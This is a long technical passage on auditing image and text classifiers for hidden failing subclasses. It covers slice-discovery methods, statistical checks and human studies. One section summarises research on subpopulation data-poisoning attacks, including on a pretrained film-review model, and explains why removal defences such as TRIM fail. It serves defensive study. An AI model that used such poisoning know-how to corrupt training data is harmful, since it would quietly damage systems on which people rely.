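Later researchers designed training methods to even out the loss of accuracy across classes, as in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020). *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) uses one such method, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, and judges it by how much more accuracy one class loses to private training than another. In the digit experiment, that difference was 19 points, because the 8s lost 20 and the 2s lost 1. A method could reduce it to zero by making the 2s lose 20 points as well, so a smaller difference is evidence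 of recovery only if accuracy on the rare class has risen.

### Deliberate damage through training data

In a *poisoning attack*, someone inserts corrupted examples into a classifier's training data. Developers who collect data from the web or from many contributors can't check every example. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jagielski, Severi and colleagues studied attacks that aim to make a classifier fail on one kind of case and behave normally on everything else. The attacker doesn't have to alter the inputs the classifier receives after training, so the failures occur on ordinary cases.

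The table shows results for three large pretrained networks that the researchers trained further on partly corrupted data. There were about as many corrupted examples as genuine examples of the target subpopulation, and the corrupted examples made up roughly 1% of the training data or less. The last two columns are averages over the five subpopulations that were damaged most.

| Task | Accuracy without attack | Points lost on the target | Points lost elsewhere |
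|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.3% | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| Sex of a person from a face (UTKFace) | 96.3% | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| Positive or negative film reviews (IMDB) | 91.3% | 12.9 | 0.5 |

These averages overstate the damage to a typical target because the researchers picked the five subpopulations after seeing the results. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also found that vulnerability varies widely between subpopulations of a census dataset. But an average loss of more than 60 points shows how much damage is possible.

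On CIFAR-10, each targeted subclass made up about 0.7% of the data, so its failure lowered overall accuracy by less than half a point. Losses on the rest of the data brought the total drop to a little under 2 points. Developers who had trained only on the corrupted data would see an accuracy of about 84.5% and have no result from clean data to compare it with.

Jagielski and colleagues tested defences that remove suspicious training examples. One of these, TRIM, repeatedly discards the examples with the highest loss. In the strongest attacks on a smaller face classifier, it eliminated a 48-point drop in accuracy on one subpopulation and reduced the drop on another from 31 points to 6, but the drop on a third grew from 24 to 26. The researchers had given TRIM the exact number of corrupted examples, which a real developer wouldn't know.

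TRIM, a defence that discards training examples with high loss, can fail when an attack succeeds. If the classifier has learned the wrong answer for a subpopulation, the genuine examples from that subpopulation have higher loss than the corrupted ones, so TRIM discards the genuine ones. Another defence, which clusters the network's features, found every corrupted example in one attack on a face classifier, but it also removed a quarter of the training set. The attack still reduced accuracy on the target subpopulation by 19 points, compared with 22 without the defence.

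The researchers also proved that no defence of this kind can always work for classifiers that decide each subpopulation's label from that subpopulation's examples alone. If corrupted examples outnumber genuine ones in a subpopulation, nothing in the data shows which are genuine. Real networks don't fully fit this description, and none of the attacks drove a subpopulation's accuracy to zero. The proof also doesn't cover defences that involve people. For example, developers could check the classifier on a carefully labelled validation set, but this could work only if the set includes the subpopulation under attack.

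### What a before-and-after test can catch

Compression is the easiest of the three to check, because developers have the original model and can run both versions on the same cases. *Compress and Compare* (2024) describes a tool that sorts images by how much the error rate changed. Developers don't have to name a subclass before making such a comparison. On CelebA, Hooker and colleagues found that rare attributes were overrepresented among the images whose classification changed, although the method did not use the attribute labels. Someone still has to work out what those images have in common, unless an automatic search for failing subclasses can do it.

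Private training allows the same comparison if developers may also train an ordinary model on the data for internal use. Because the two models come from separate training runs, developers need to train each several times to distinguish harm caused by privacy from chance variation. They need subclass labels to measure that harm for a particular subclass or to use any method that adjusts training group by group. Compression schemes such as *FairQuant* (2026), which assigns different precision to different parts of a medical image classifier, also rely on group information to protect the worst-served group.

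Developers usually have no clean version of a poisoned model to compare it with. If they had one from an earlier round of training, comparing the two on trusted test cases could reveal the attack. Otherwise, they have to know which subpopulation to test and collect correctly labelled cases of it from a source the attacker couldn't reach. If they take the test set from the same poisoned data, some of its labels may be wrong in the same way, and the classifier's mistakes on those cases would count as correct.

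## How are failing subclasses found when nobody has labelled them?

Auditing subclass performance requires subclass labels, so someone must first decide which subclasses to label. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to choose them for a trained classifier, using only its test set. In *schema completion*, experts list the subclasses in advance and label every test case. In *error auditing*, an expert looks for patterns in the classifier's mistakes and labels only the subclasses that look suspicious. In *algorithmic measurement*, a program searches the test cases for groups with many errors, and a person works out what the cases in each group have in common.

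### Listing the subclasses in advance

The subclass results for hip fractures and MURA came from schema completion, in which experts list the subclasses before they see any predictions. The results therefore don't depend on anyone spotting a pattern. A professional body could also set one list for every product of a given kind.

But a list protects only against failures that the people who wrote it thought of. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues mention a system for detecting bleeding in head scans. Its developers reported results for each type of bleed, but not for bleeds of different sizes, locations or ages, so a system that missed most small bleeds could have passed that test. Lists also go out of date, because new treatments change how patients' images look and new diseases aren't on the list.

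Regulators mostly ask for evidence of this kind. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, recommends reporting performance by patient characteristics such as sex, age, race and disease severity, and by geographic site and equipment. The FDA also warns that acceptable results in some subgroups can mask poor results in others. The recommendations are not binding, and in April 2026 MedTech Dive reported that the agency still planned to issue a final version. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require providers of high-risk systems to use sufficiently representative test data and to document accuracy for the specific groups of people the system is intended to be used on. That wording covers patient groups, such as older people, more clearly than subclasses of a condition, such as untreated pneumothoraces.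 In pathology, Homeyer and colleagues found in 2022 that US requirements for test data were much more specific than European ones, since the FDA expects separate results by medical characteristics, demographics and scanning equipment. They also found that neither set of rules specifies how developers can meet the requirements or prove that they have.

### Looking through the mistakes

Error auditing is how the radiologist found the chest-drain failure, and the miss rates at 50% specificity, 15% without a drain and 1% with one, suggest why the pattern was easy to see. If a fifth of all cases had no drain, their share of the missed cases was

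$$\frac{0.2\times0.15}{0.2\times0.15+0.8\times0.01}\approx 79\%.$$

A radiologist would notice that four out of five missed cases lacked a drain when most pneumothoraces in the dataset had one.

Rare subclasses are much harder to spot. Suppose a subclass makes up 1% of the diseased cases, and a classifier misses half of it but only 5% of everything else. The subclass then accounts for about 9% of the misses, so an auditor who reads 50 missed cases can expect to see four or five examples of it. The auditor may notice if these examples share an obvious feature, but will probably take them for ordinary mistakes if the feature is subtle or one that radiologists don't usually look for. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues are especially concerned about subclasses that are rare, medically important and often misclassified.

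### The simplest search: k-means

Both approaches take a lot of expert time. An algorithm can narrow down the cases an expert has to read, and researchers call this automatic search *slice discovery*.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried it with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Given the features $v_i$ of each case and a number $k$, k-means looks for $k$ centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ that make the total squared distance from each case to its nearest centre as small as possible:

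$$\min_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k}\;\sum_i \min_j \lVert v_i-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

It starts with provisional centres, assigns every case to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The full search has five steps:

1. Take all the test cases in one superclass, such as pneumothorax, and compute their features with the trained classifier.
2. Run k-means on these features with $k$ equal to 2, 3, 4 and 5.
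3. For each $k$, consider only clusters with more than 100 cases, and pick the two whose error rates differ most.
4. Of the pairs this produces, keep the one whose centres are farthest apart.
5. Have an expert compare the high-error cluster with the low-error one.

To test the search, the researchers counted how often known subclasses appeared in the two clusters. The algorithm had not used the subclass labels.

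| Superclass | Subclass | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster | Share of superclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXR14 pneumothorax | With a chest drain | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 large carnivores | Bears | 36% | 6% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 outdoor scenes | Forests | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 household objects | Lamps | 28% | 12% | 20% |
| MURA abnormal | Implanted metal | 29% | 26% | 11% |
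| MURA abnormal | Degenerative disease | 12% | 8% | 43% |

An expert comparing the two pneumothorax clusters would easily notice the difference in drains. But the high-error cluster may not contain most of the untreated patients. If the two clusters covered all the pneumothoraces, an overall drain share of 80% would mean that the high-error cluster held only about 6% of the cases and about a quarter of the untreated ones. So a cluster can be good enough to reveal a subclass but miss too many of its members to replace labelling.

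The clusters from CIFAR-100 are less clear. Just over a third of the images in the high-error carnivore cluster are bears, so a person looking through them would have to notice that bears are unusually common.

The search failed on MURA. Degenerative disease, the network's worst subclass, makes up 43% of the abnormal cases but at most 12% of either cluster the search returned, so at least 72% of the degenerative cases were in neither cluster. The test set has only 714 cases, normal and abnormal together, so few clusters of abnormal cases could have more than 100 members. The features may also have contributed to the failure, because this kind of search can find only subclasses that are separate in the feature space.

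K-means also has the weakness of ignoring errors when it forms clusters. It groups cases by whatever varies most in their features, and error rates are compared only afterwards. If the largest differences have nothing to do with the failure, every cluster will contain a similar mixture of correctly and incorrectly classified cases. Homeyer and colleagues recommend k-means to pathology developers only as an aid, and advise them to examine any underperforming cluster further.

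### Domino: clustering by appearance and error together

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) addressed both weaknesses in *Domino*. Their method takes its features from the shared image-text space of a model like CLIP rather than from the classifier under test, so it can separate two subclasses even if the classifier never learned to tell them apart. In a specialised field such as radiology, the method needs a model trained on images and text from that field.

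Domino then fits a *mixture model*, which treats the data as coming from $K$ overlapping clusters. Write $e_i$ for the embedding of case $i$, $y_i$ for its true label and $\hat y_i$ for the classifier's prediction. Cluster $j$ has a size $\alpha_j$, a bell curve over embeddings with centre $\mu_j$ and spread $\Sigma_j$, and its own probabilities $P_j$ for each true label and each prediction. An algorithm adjusts all of these to maximise

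$$\sum_i \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j\;\mathcal N(e_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\;P_j(y_i)^{\gamma}\;P_j(\hat y_i)^{\gamma}.$$

The bell curve favours clusters of images that look alike, while the last two factors favour clusters in which the classifier makes the same kind of mistake. $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. With $\gamma=0$, the labels and predictions have no effect, and the result is ordinary clustering by appearance. If $\gamma$ is very large, the clusters group errors by type, whether or not the images look alike.

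Missed cases tend to be grouped in the same cluster, provided that their images are not too far apart. Suppose a diseased patient's image lies exactly between two equally large clusters of diseased patients, and the classifier misses 60% of the patients in one cluster and 10% of those in the other. With $\gamma=1$, the patient belongs to the high-error cluster with probability $0.6/(0.6+0.1)\approx 86\%$ if the classifier missed them, and $0.4/(0.4+0.9)\approx 31\%$ if it detected them. With $\gamma=2$, the probability for a missed patient rises to about 97%.

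Once the clusters are fitted, Domino ranks them by how much the predictions differ from the true labels, then looks for phrases that describe the worst ones. For a cluster of Arctic foxes, it subtracts the average embedding of the whole fox class from the cluster's average, which would otherwise probably lie closest to the word "fox". The result is the direction in which the cluster differs from a typical fox. Domino then picks the candidate phrases that point most nearly in that direction, such as phrases about snow or white fur.

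### Spotlight: searching for high loss

Instead of dividing the whole test set into clusters, a program can look directly for regions where the classifier does badly. d'Eon and colleagues (2022) do this in *The Spotlight*. They place a centre $\mu$ in the classifier's own feature space and give each case a weight $w_i$ that falls with its distance from the centre. The algorithm moves the centre and changes the width of the region to maximise the weighted average loss:

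$$\max\;\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i w_i\ge S$$

Without the minimum size $S$, the region would shrink to the single worst case. To find several regions, the algorithm reduces the loss of the cases it has already covered and starts again.

Spotlight doesn't require developers to guess how many clusters the data contain. But it selects regions only by how large the loss is, so a region can mix missed cancers with false alarms if both have high loss and lie close together. Domino tends to separate these two kinds of error because their true labels and predictions differ. Spotlight also returns cases without a description, so a person has to interpret them.

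### Methods that name the failure

Several newer methods reverse the order by describing the images in words first, then looking for descriptions that go with errors. *HiBug2* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates attributes suited to the task, labels the images with them and measures accuracy on combinations of attributes. A result such as "dogs, indoors, at night" needs no further interpretation. However, ten attributes with three values each already give 3,675 combinations of one, two or three values, many of them with too few images to measure accuracy, so the method needs an efficient way to enumerate them.

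*LADDER* (Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) looks for failing subclasses without a fixed list of attributes. It maps the classifier's features into a space shared with text and retrieves sentences, for example from image captions or radiology reports, that fit the correctly classified cases better than the misclassified ones. A large language model reads these sentences and proposes explanations for the errors, such as that the classifier relies on chest drains. The method then tests each explanation by comparing the errors on images with and without the suspected feature. It can use medical knowledge that nobody listed in advance, but it misses kinds of cases that the text never mentions.

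In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that such descriptions come from a separate model and may have little to do with how the classifier reached its answer. For example, they trained a network on CelebA to predict a person's sex. For one cluster of misclassified women, Domino's way of choosing words produced "man", and another text-based method produced "native".

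Their alternative works on a *concept bottleneck model*, a network that first estimates whether each concept on a list is present, such as "medium size" or "lake background" for birds, and then predicts the label from those estimates alone. Every wrong label must therefore come from wrong concept estimates or from the step that combines them.

CB-SLICE uses only the validation cases that the network misclassified. It begins by picking out the concepts with the most influence on the label. Let $\hat c_i$ be the estimated probability that concept $i$ is present and $\hat y$ the predicted probabilities of the labels. Setting the concept by hand to absent (0) or present (1) changes $\hat y$ to $\hat y_{c_i=0}$ or $\hat y_{c_i=1}$. The concept's score is

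$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D\big(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\Vert\,\hat y\big)+\hat c_i\,D\big(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\Vert\,\hat y\big),$$

where $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The formula weights each setting by the network's own estimate. If the network is 99% sure that a concept is present and it is in fact absent, the correct setting gets a weight of only 1%. The score can therefore overlook concepts that the network gets confidently wrong.

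CB-SLICE then clusters the misclassified cases with a mixture model, much as Domino does, but over the scores of the selected concepts. Two extra loss terms favour clusters whose cases share both true and predicted concepts. To describe a cluster, CB-SLICE again sets each concept by hand and keeps those that most change the probability that a case belongs to that cluster.

On Waterbirds, this produced a more specific explanation than "landbirds on water". One cluster contained landbirds that the network had misclassified as waterbirds after wrongly predicting that they were medium-sized. About 94% of the birds labelled medium-sized are waterbirds. The network classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone could not explain the mistakes.

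In other clusters, the network estimated the listed concepts correctly but still chose the wrong label. Konforti and colleagues found that this tends to happen when a combination of concepts is rare in training. In CelebA, for example, only about 1.5% of the men had blond hair without a big nose, compared with 22% of the women. The repair depends on which step failed. More examples of the rare combination could fix the step that combines concepts into a label, while correcting misjudged sizes requires a better concept estimator.

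### Planted failures and precision at 10

Researchers compare these methods by planting failures in the data or by hiding known subclass labels from the search. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 such tests from photographs, medical images and time series. In each test, they made one subclass rare, gave it wrong labels or made it an exception to a spurious correlation in the rest of the data.

The usual score is *precision at 10*. For each cluster, take the ten cases that most clearly belong to it. If $S^*_i$ is a planted subclass and $T_j$ is the set of ten cases from cluster $j$, the score for $m$ planted subclasses is

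$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\max_j\;\frac{\lvert T_j\cap S^*_i\rvert}{10}.$$

Only the cluster that best matches each planted subclass counts toward the score. A score of 1 means that every planted subclass has a cluster whose ten clearest members all belong to that subclass. This fits how people use the results, since an expert will probably look at a few typical cases from each cluster.

In tests by Eyuboglu and colleagues, Domino identified 36% of the 1,235 planted subclasses. That was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, but it still missed almost two-thirds of them. Its description gave the exact name of the subclass in 35% of the tests.

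Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with five other methods on four datasets, each with two planted or known failures. The datasets were Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift, in which cats usually appear indoors and dogs outdoors, and MNIST-Sum, in which the network adds two handwritten digits. In MNIST-Sum they coloured 90% of the pairs of 1s red and made pairs of 2s rarer. GEORGE, one of the five other methods, is the clustering step of a training method by Sohoni and colleagues.

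The table shows precision at 10, averaged over five runs, for concept bottleneck models that learned the concepts first and the labels afterwards.

| Dataset | k-means | Spotlight | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| CelebA | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| MetaShift | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
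| MNIST-Sum | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.95 |

CB-SLICE has the highest score on three datasets and is level with GEORGE on MetaShift. Its lead over Domino on Waterbirds is uncertain, because the standard deviation across runs was 0.07 for CB-SLICE and 0.03 for Domino. On CelebA and MNIST-Sum, its lead is too large to be due to such variation.

However, CB-SLICE had two advantages in this comparison. On all four datasets, its concept list included attributes that defined the failures, such as the background in Waterbirds and the colour red in MNIST-Sum, so the network had learned these attributes from labels. In practice, developers who don't know about a failure may well leave its cause off the list. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a complete and accurate set of concepts. Schema completion has the same problem, although a list of general concepts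 can still reveal a combination that nobody thought to test.

Its other advantage is that it searches only among errors. Suppose a subclass makes up 5% of the cases, and the network misclassifies 40% of it but only 5% of everything else. The subclass then accounts for about 30% of all errors, so ten errors picked at random would include about three of its cases. Ten cases picked at random from the whole dataset would usually include one or none. Konforti and colleagues suggest that this restriction probably explains their method's lead. Searching only among errors is sensible when looking for failures, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from that and how much from the concepts.

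Methods that return more clusters can also get a higher precision at 10 by chance, because each planted subclass is matched with the cluster that scores best for it. If a subclass makes up 20% of the cases and the clusters are random, the best of two clusters will score 0.27 on average and the best of twenty about 0.45.

The score also leaves out every case after the tenth. On Waterbirds, Domino scored 0.72, but only 17% of all the cases in its matched clusters came from the planted subclasses, compared with 70% for CB-SLICE. An expert reading ten typical cases might reach the right conclusion from either method, but accuracy measured on Domino's whole cluster would be based mostly on cases from outside the subclass.

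### Estimating attributes that nobody recorded

Sometimes developers know which attributes might matter but have no record of them. A hospital's images, for example, may come without the patient's age, the camera model or any note of image quality. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, a method that estimates the missing attributes from the images. It needs a small set of images with the true values recorded.

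For each attribute, a separate network predicts a value, such as "poor quality". Such predictions are often too confident, so CAPRA corrects them on the labelled set. If $s$ is the network's vector of scores for an image, $\hat v$ the value it considers most likely and $v$ any possible value, the corrected probability is

$$q_v=(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{softmax}(s/\tau)_v+\lambda\,C_{\hat v,v}.$$

The softmax turns scores into probabilities, and dividing the scores by a number $\tau$ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. $C_{\hat v,v}$ is based on how often images predicted as $\hat v$ have the true value $v$. Suppose the softened probability of poor quality is 90%, but only 70% of the labelled images with that prediction are poor. With $\lambda=0.5$, the corrected probability is 80%. To avoid leakage between images of the same patient, CAPRA never uses one to calibrate another.

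Developers can then compare performance across the estimated groups. The method also gives each attribute a weight, which is high if the estimates are reliable and performance differs between the attribute's values. On BRSET, a collection of retinal photographs, image quality was estimated most reliably, but patient age got the highest weight because it was more closely related to errors. Most of the benefit of calibration came from recording the attributes for 2% to 5% of the images.

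CAPRA's estimated groups match the real ones better on some datasets than on others. Their agreement with the recorded values of the most important attribute was 83% on BRSET and 82% on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, compared with 38% and 29% for clustering the images without any attributes. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, CAPRA's agreement was 71%, slightly below the 72% from clustering images alone and well below the 84% from a method that clusters maps of the image regions the classifier relies on.

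For an audit, it matters more whether the estimated groups show the right performance gap, and CAPRA's groups did not do so reliably. They gave a gap of 19.0 points on BRSET, compared with 4.9 points using the recorded attributes. The gap was 22.5 points instead of 6.3 on CheXpert, and 10.8 instead of 33.4 on HAM10000. Random mistakes in assigning cases to groups would shrink the gap. If 80% of the estimates are right in each of two equally large groups, the measured gap is only 60% of the true one. Such mistakes could explain the result on HAM10000 but not the inflated gaps on the other two datasets, where the attribute estimates may tend to be wrong on the same images that the classifier gets wrong. Developers can therefore use CAPRA to decide where to look, but they would need recorded attributes to measure how large a failure is.

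Li and colleagues also passed the estimated groups to five methods meant to improve training for neglected groups. They tested each method with and without CAPRA on the three datasets. With CAPRA, worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each label, rose in 11. Some of the gains are too small to distinguish from variation between runs.

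| Dataset | Training method | Worst-group accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | JTT, which trains again with more weight on earlier errors | 27.6% → 41.0% | 56.1% → 69.5% |
| HAM10000 | DFR, which retrains only the final layer on balanced data | 26.8% → 28.0% | 68.7% → 69.0% |
| CheXpert | JTT | 61.5% → 66.9% | 81.0% → 78.6% |
| CheXpert | DFR | 77.7% → 74.5% | 89.5% → 81.0% |

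The improvement with JTT on HAM10000 is large, though the network still misclassified 59% of the worst group. With DFR on CheXpert, CAPRA lowered both figures, and DFR without CAPRA had the best worst-group accuracy of any combination there. Li and colleagues suggest that CAPRA's estimates add little to a method that already handles the main groups well. That could explain why accuracy did not improve, but not why balanced accuracy fell by 8.5 points. CAPRA's groups also matched the recorded attributes least well on CheXpert, so the training may have favoured the wrong cases.

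## How can a discovered subclass be checked?

A program that searches for sets with many errors will usually find one, even if the classifier's mistakes are scattered at random. Suppose a classifier has a 90% chance of being right on each case, and someone divides 5,000 test cases into 100 random sets of 50. The average set contains 45 correct answers, but the worst typically contains only 39, an accuracy of 78%. There is a 92% chance that at least one set scores 80% or lower. Tested on its own, a set with 39 correct answers has a p-value of 0.009, which looks like good evidence of a subclass failure even though the errors are random.

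Real searches exaggerate more than this, because most of them use the errors to decide which cases belong together.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that chance also inflates the usual summaries of how much groups differ, including the gap between the best and worst group. For the variance between $K$ groups, they calculated the excess exactly:

$$\mathbb E[\text{measured variance}]=\text{true variance}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

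Here $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of the accuracy measured on group $k$. In the example, it is 4.2 points for each set of 50, so the measured accuracies would vary by about that much even though the true accuracies are identical.

A confidence interval made by resampling the test cases can still suggest that accuracy differs between groups when it doesn't. Lum and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100 equally accurate groups with 50 cases each, and the usual 95% interval for the variance in accuracy between groups never included the true value of zero. Resampling adds noise to the sampling noise already in the results, and an interval that corrected for both included zero 99.7% of the time.

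### Three claims about a set

Someone who says that a classifier fails on untreated patients because they have no chest drain is making three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The set underperforms | Accuracy is low on new cases that a fixed rule assigns to the set, by more than chance or the search itself would produce |
| The set is coherent | Its cases share something that other cases mostly lack |
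| The named attribute causes the errors | The classifier's answers change when only that attribute changes |

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as finding a set that is as coherent as possible and whose average loss exceeds the overall average by a chosen margin. A set can meet both conditions and still mislead people about which cases fail, as the human studies below show.

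### Measuring a set on new cases

To check whether a set really underperforms, developers can search for it in one part of their data, freeze the rule that decides which cases belong to it, and measure accuracy on the cases that fit the rule in another part, which the search never used. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) suggests, for example, fitting a decision tree to one part, treating each leaf as a group, and testing those groups on the other part. In the example of random sets, the set that looked worst in the search would have an expected accuracy of 90% on new cases.

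The frozen rule must not depend on whether the classifier got a case right. Domino's formula uses both true labels and predictions, so it would again tend to group the errors together, and the new data would seem to confirm the failure.

Developers who test several sets also need to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by that number. With 100 sets and a 5% level, each p-value must be below 0.0005, so a set of 50 cases would count as a failure only if the classifier got 36 or fewer right (72%). Real failures are easier to confirm if the developers pick the five most suspicious sets and test only those on new data, because a set then counts as a failure at 39 or fewer correct answers.

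The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)}\le \frac{i\,\alpha}{m},$$

and flags the $i$ sets with the smallest p-values. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses it to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. With $\alpha=5\%$, an auditor who flags 20 groups should expect about one false alarm at most. If no group has a real gap, every flag is false, so the procedure then limits the chance of flagging anything at all, as *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out.

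Some searches, such as Spotlight, try too many sets to count. Developers can still check whether chance could explain the result by shuffling the errors among test cases with the same label and repeating the whole search. If the search finds equally bad sets in the shuffled data, the original set is not evidence of a failure.

### Two studies of clinical monitoring

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues examined whether automatic search can help hospitals monitor a classifier. They used a version of Domino that uses the classifier's predictions but not the true labels, which a hospital doesn't have for new patients. They fitted 15 groups on validation images and then assigned separate test images to those groups.

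They began with planted failures, adding two artefacts to chest X-rays: a hospital tag in one corner and bright vertical lines. In the training data, each artefact appeared in a share $p$ of the X-rays with the disease and $1-p$ of those without it, with $p$ set to 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. In the test data, each artefact appeared in half of the X-rays with the disease and half of those without it.

An auditor who knew only about the lines would have found a gap in accuracy but missed the much larger gaps that the tag created. Although the search had no record of either artefact, it found groups whose accuracies matched those of the true combinations. It also found at least one group that matched none of them, possibly because the original X-rays differ in other ways.

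The researchers proposed two measures for judging a division $\mathcal S$ of the data into groups. The *performance gap* is the difference between the best and worst group's accuracy. *Average purity* measures how well the groups match a list $A$ of known attributes:

$$\mathrm{AP}(\mathcal S)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\;\max_{s\in \mathcal S_a}\frac{n_{s,a}}{n_s+c}$$

Here $\mathcal S_a$ is the set of groups in which $a$ is the most common attribute, $n_s$ is the size of group $s$, and $n_{s,a}$ is the number of cases in group $s$ with attribute $a$. The constant $c$ lowers the score of very small groups. As the researchers increased the predictions' influence on the clustering, the performance gap grew for a while before purity fell, so they chose the level of influence just before purity dropped.

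Both measures need a comparison with random groups. Chance inflates the performance gap, and a random group can look pure if an attribute is common. For example, about 85% of the X-rays in the test set are frontal views, so a large random group would be about 85% frontal.

In the real-world test, on 223,228 chest X-rays from CheXpertPlus, the search consistently found groups where a classifier for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) had an accuracy below 60%, while most groups were near 90%. Grouping the X-rays by sex, age or other recorded attributes revealed much smaller gaps. In a collection of skin-lesion photographs, the search found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions with an accuracy of 5%.

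The second study, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), used the same X-rays and search method as the first, so it is not an independent replication. It added sensitivity, specificity and AUC, tests of statistical significance, and a profile of the recorded attributes in each group. It applied a Bonferroni correction to the performance comparisons and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the profiles.

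| | 15 discovered groups | 17 groups from recorded attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61–0.92 | 0.80–0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 0.10–0.98 | 0.39–0.60 |
| AUC | 0.67–0.89 | 0.82–0.88 |
| Groups with a significant difference in accuracy | 11 | 8 |
| Groups with a significant difference in sensitivity | 7 | 6 |

(The abstract gives 0.90 as the highest accuracy of a discovered group.) The smallest discovered group has 223 test images, so chance alone cannot explain the widest gaps. But the worst group is probably a product of the search method. Its sensitivity is 98% and its specificity 2%, so the classifier labeled almost every image in it positive. The clustering used the classifier's predictions, so it could group positive predictions together. Such a group always has sensitivity close to 100% and specificity close to zero, and its accuracy is the share of positive predictions that are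 correct.

The overall accuracy (87%), sensitivity (47%) and specificity (94%) imply that about 58% of the classifier's positive predictions on the whole test set are correct, give or take a few points for rounding. The worst group's accuracy of 61% is therefore no lower than expected from any collection of positive predictions. The group's low AUC is also weak evidence, because picking cases with similar scores makes them harder to rank.

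The skin-lesion group looks similar. The classifier was 5% accurate on this group, so it must have called roughly 95% or more of the group's benign lesions malignant. A fairer test would compare each discovered group with randomly chosen images that have the same predicted scores, but neither study reports one.

The profiles linked the X-ray groups most strongly to how the image was taken, such as frontal or side view, and to tubes and other devices. Some differences could not be explained from the records, including a 24-point gap in sensitivity between two groups with devices in common. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images and text, the gaps stayed about the same size, but the profiles now linked four of the 15 groups to lung disease, compared with none before. The descriptions developers get therefore depend partly on the model that supplies the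 features.

Bissoto and colleagues acknowledge that they can describe groups only by recorded attributes, and that their profiles show associations, not causes. They still suggest sending some kinds of patients for manual review. The classifier's sensitivity was 10% in a group they associate with men with a high body mass index, and 17% in one they associate with older patients.

Their own figures for all patients with these characteristics don't support that advice. Sensitivity was 48% for men, 47% for patients with a body mass index above 40 and 45% for patients over 60, compared with 47% overall. They don't report sensitivity for men with a high body mass index, and it could be lower than for either group alone. But the problem that the "older patients" group seems to reveal can't affect most patients over 60.

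### Do people describe the failure correctly?

It is easy to describe a group of errors in a misleading way. Suppose a detector finds the stop sign in 90% of all photographs and in 90% of the 200 taken in snow. If a search gathers the 20 snowy photographs that the detector missed, a person will see snow in every one and may conclude that snow is the problem, even though the detector does no worse in snow than it does overall.

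Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often this happens. They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and chose five of these objects to study: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took four sets of images from Domino, four from a similar method called PlaneSpot and four made of randomly chosen errors. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 sets, without knowing where they came from. They looked at 20 images from each set and described the kind of image on which the network does worse.

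The researchers then looked for other images that fitted each description. They used CLIP to rank photographs of the object, kept up to 40 that a person confirmed as matching, and measured how often the network detected the object. A description counted as correct if the detection rate was at least 20 points lower than on a comparison sample. They found enough matching images for 136 of the 180 descriptions.

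| Source of the set | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's sets looked as coherent as Domino's but led to fewer correct descriptions. Across both methods, the number of images that fitted a description barely correlated with whether the description was correct (0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of the two methods' sets.

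People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each set, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the sets from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of the sets, each student gave a different description.

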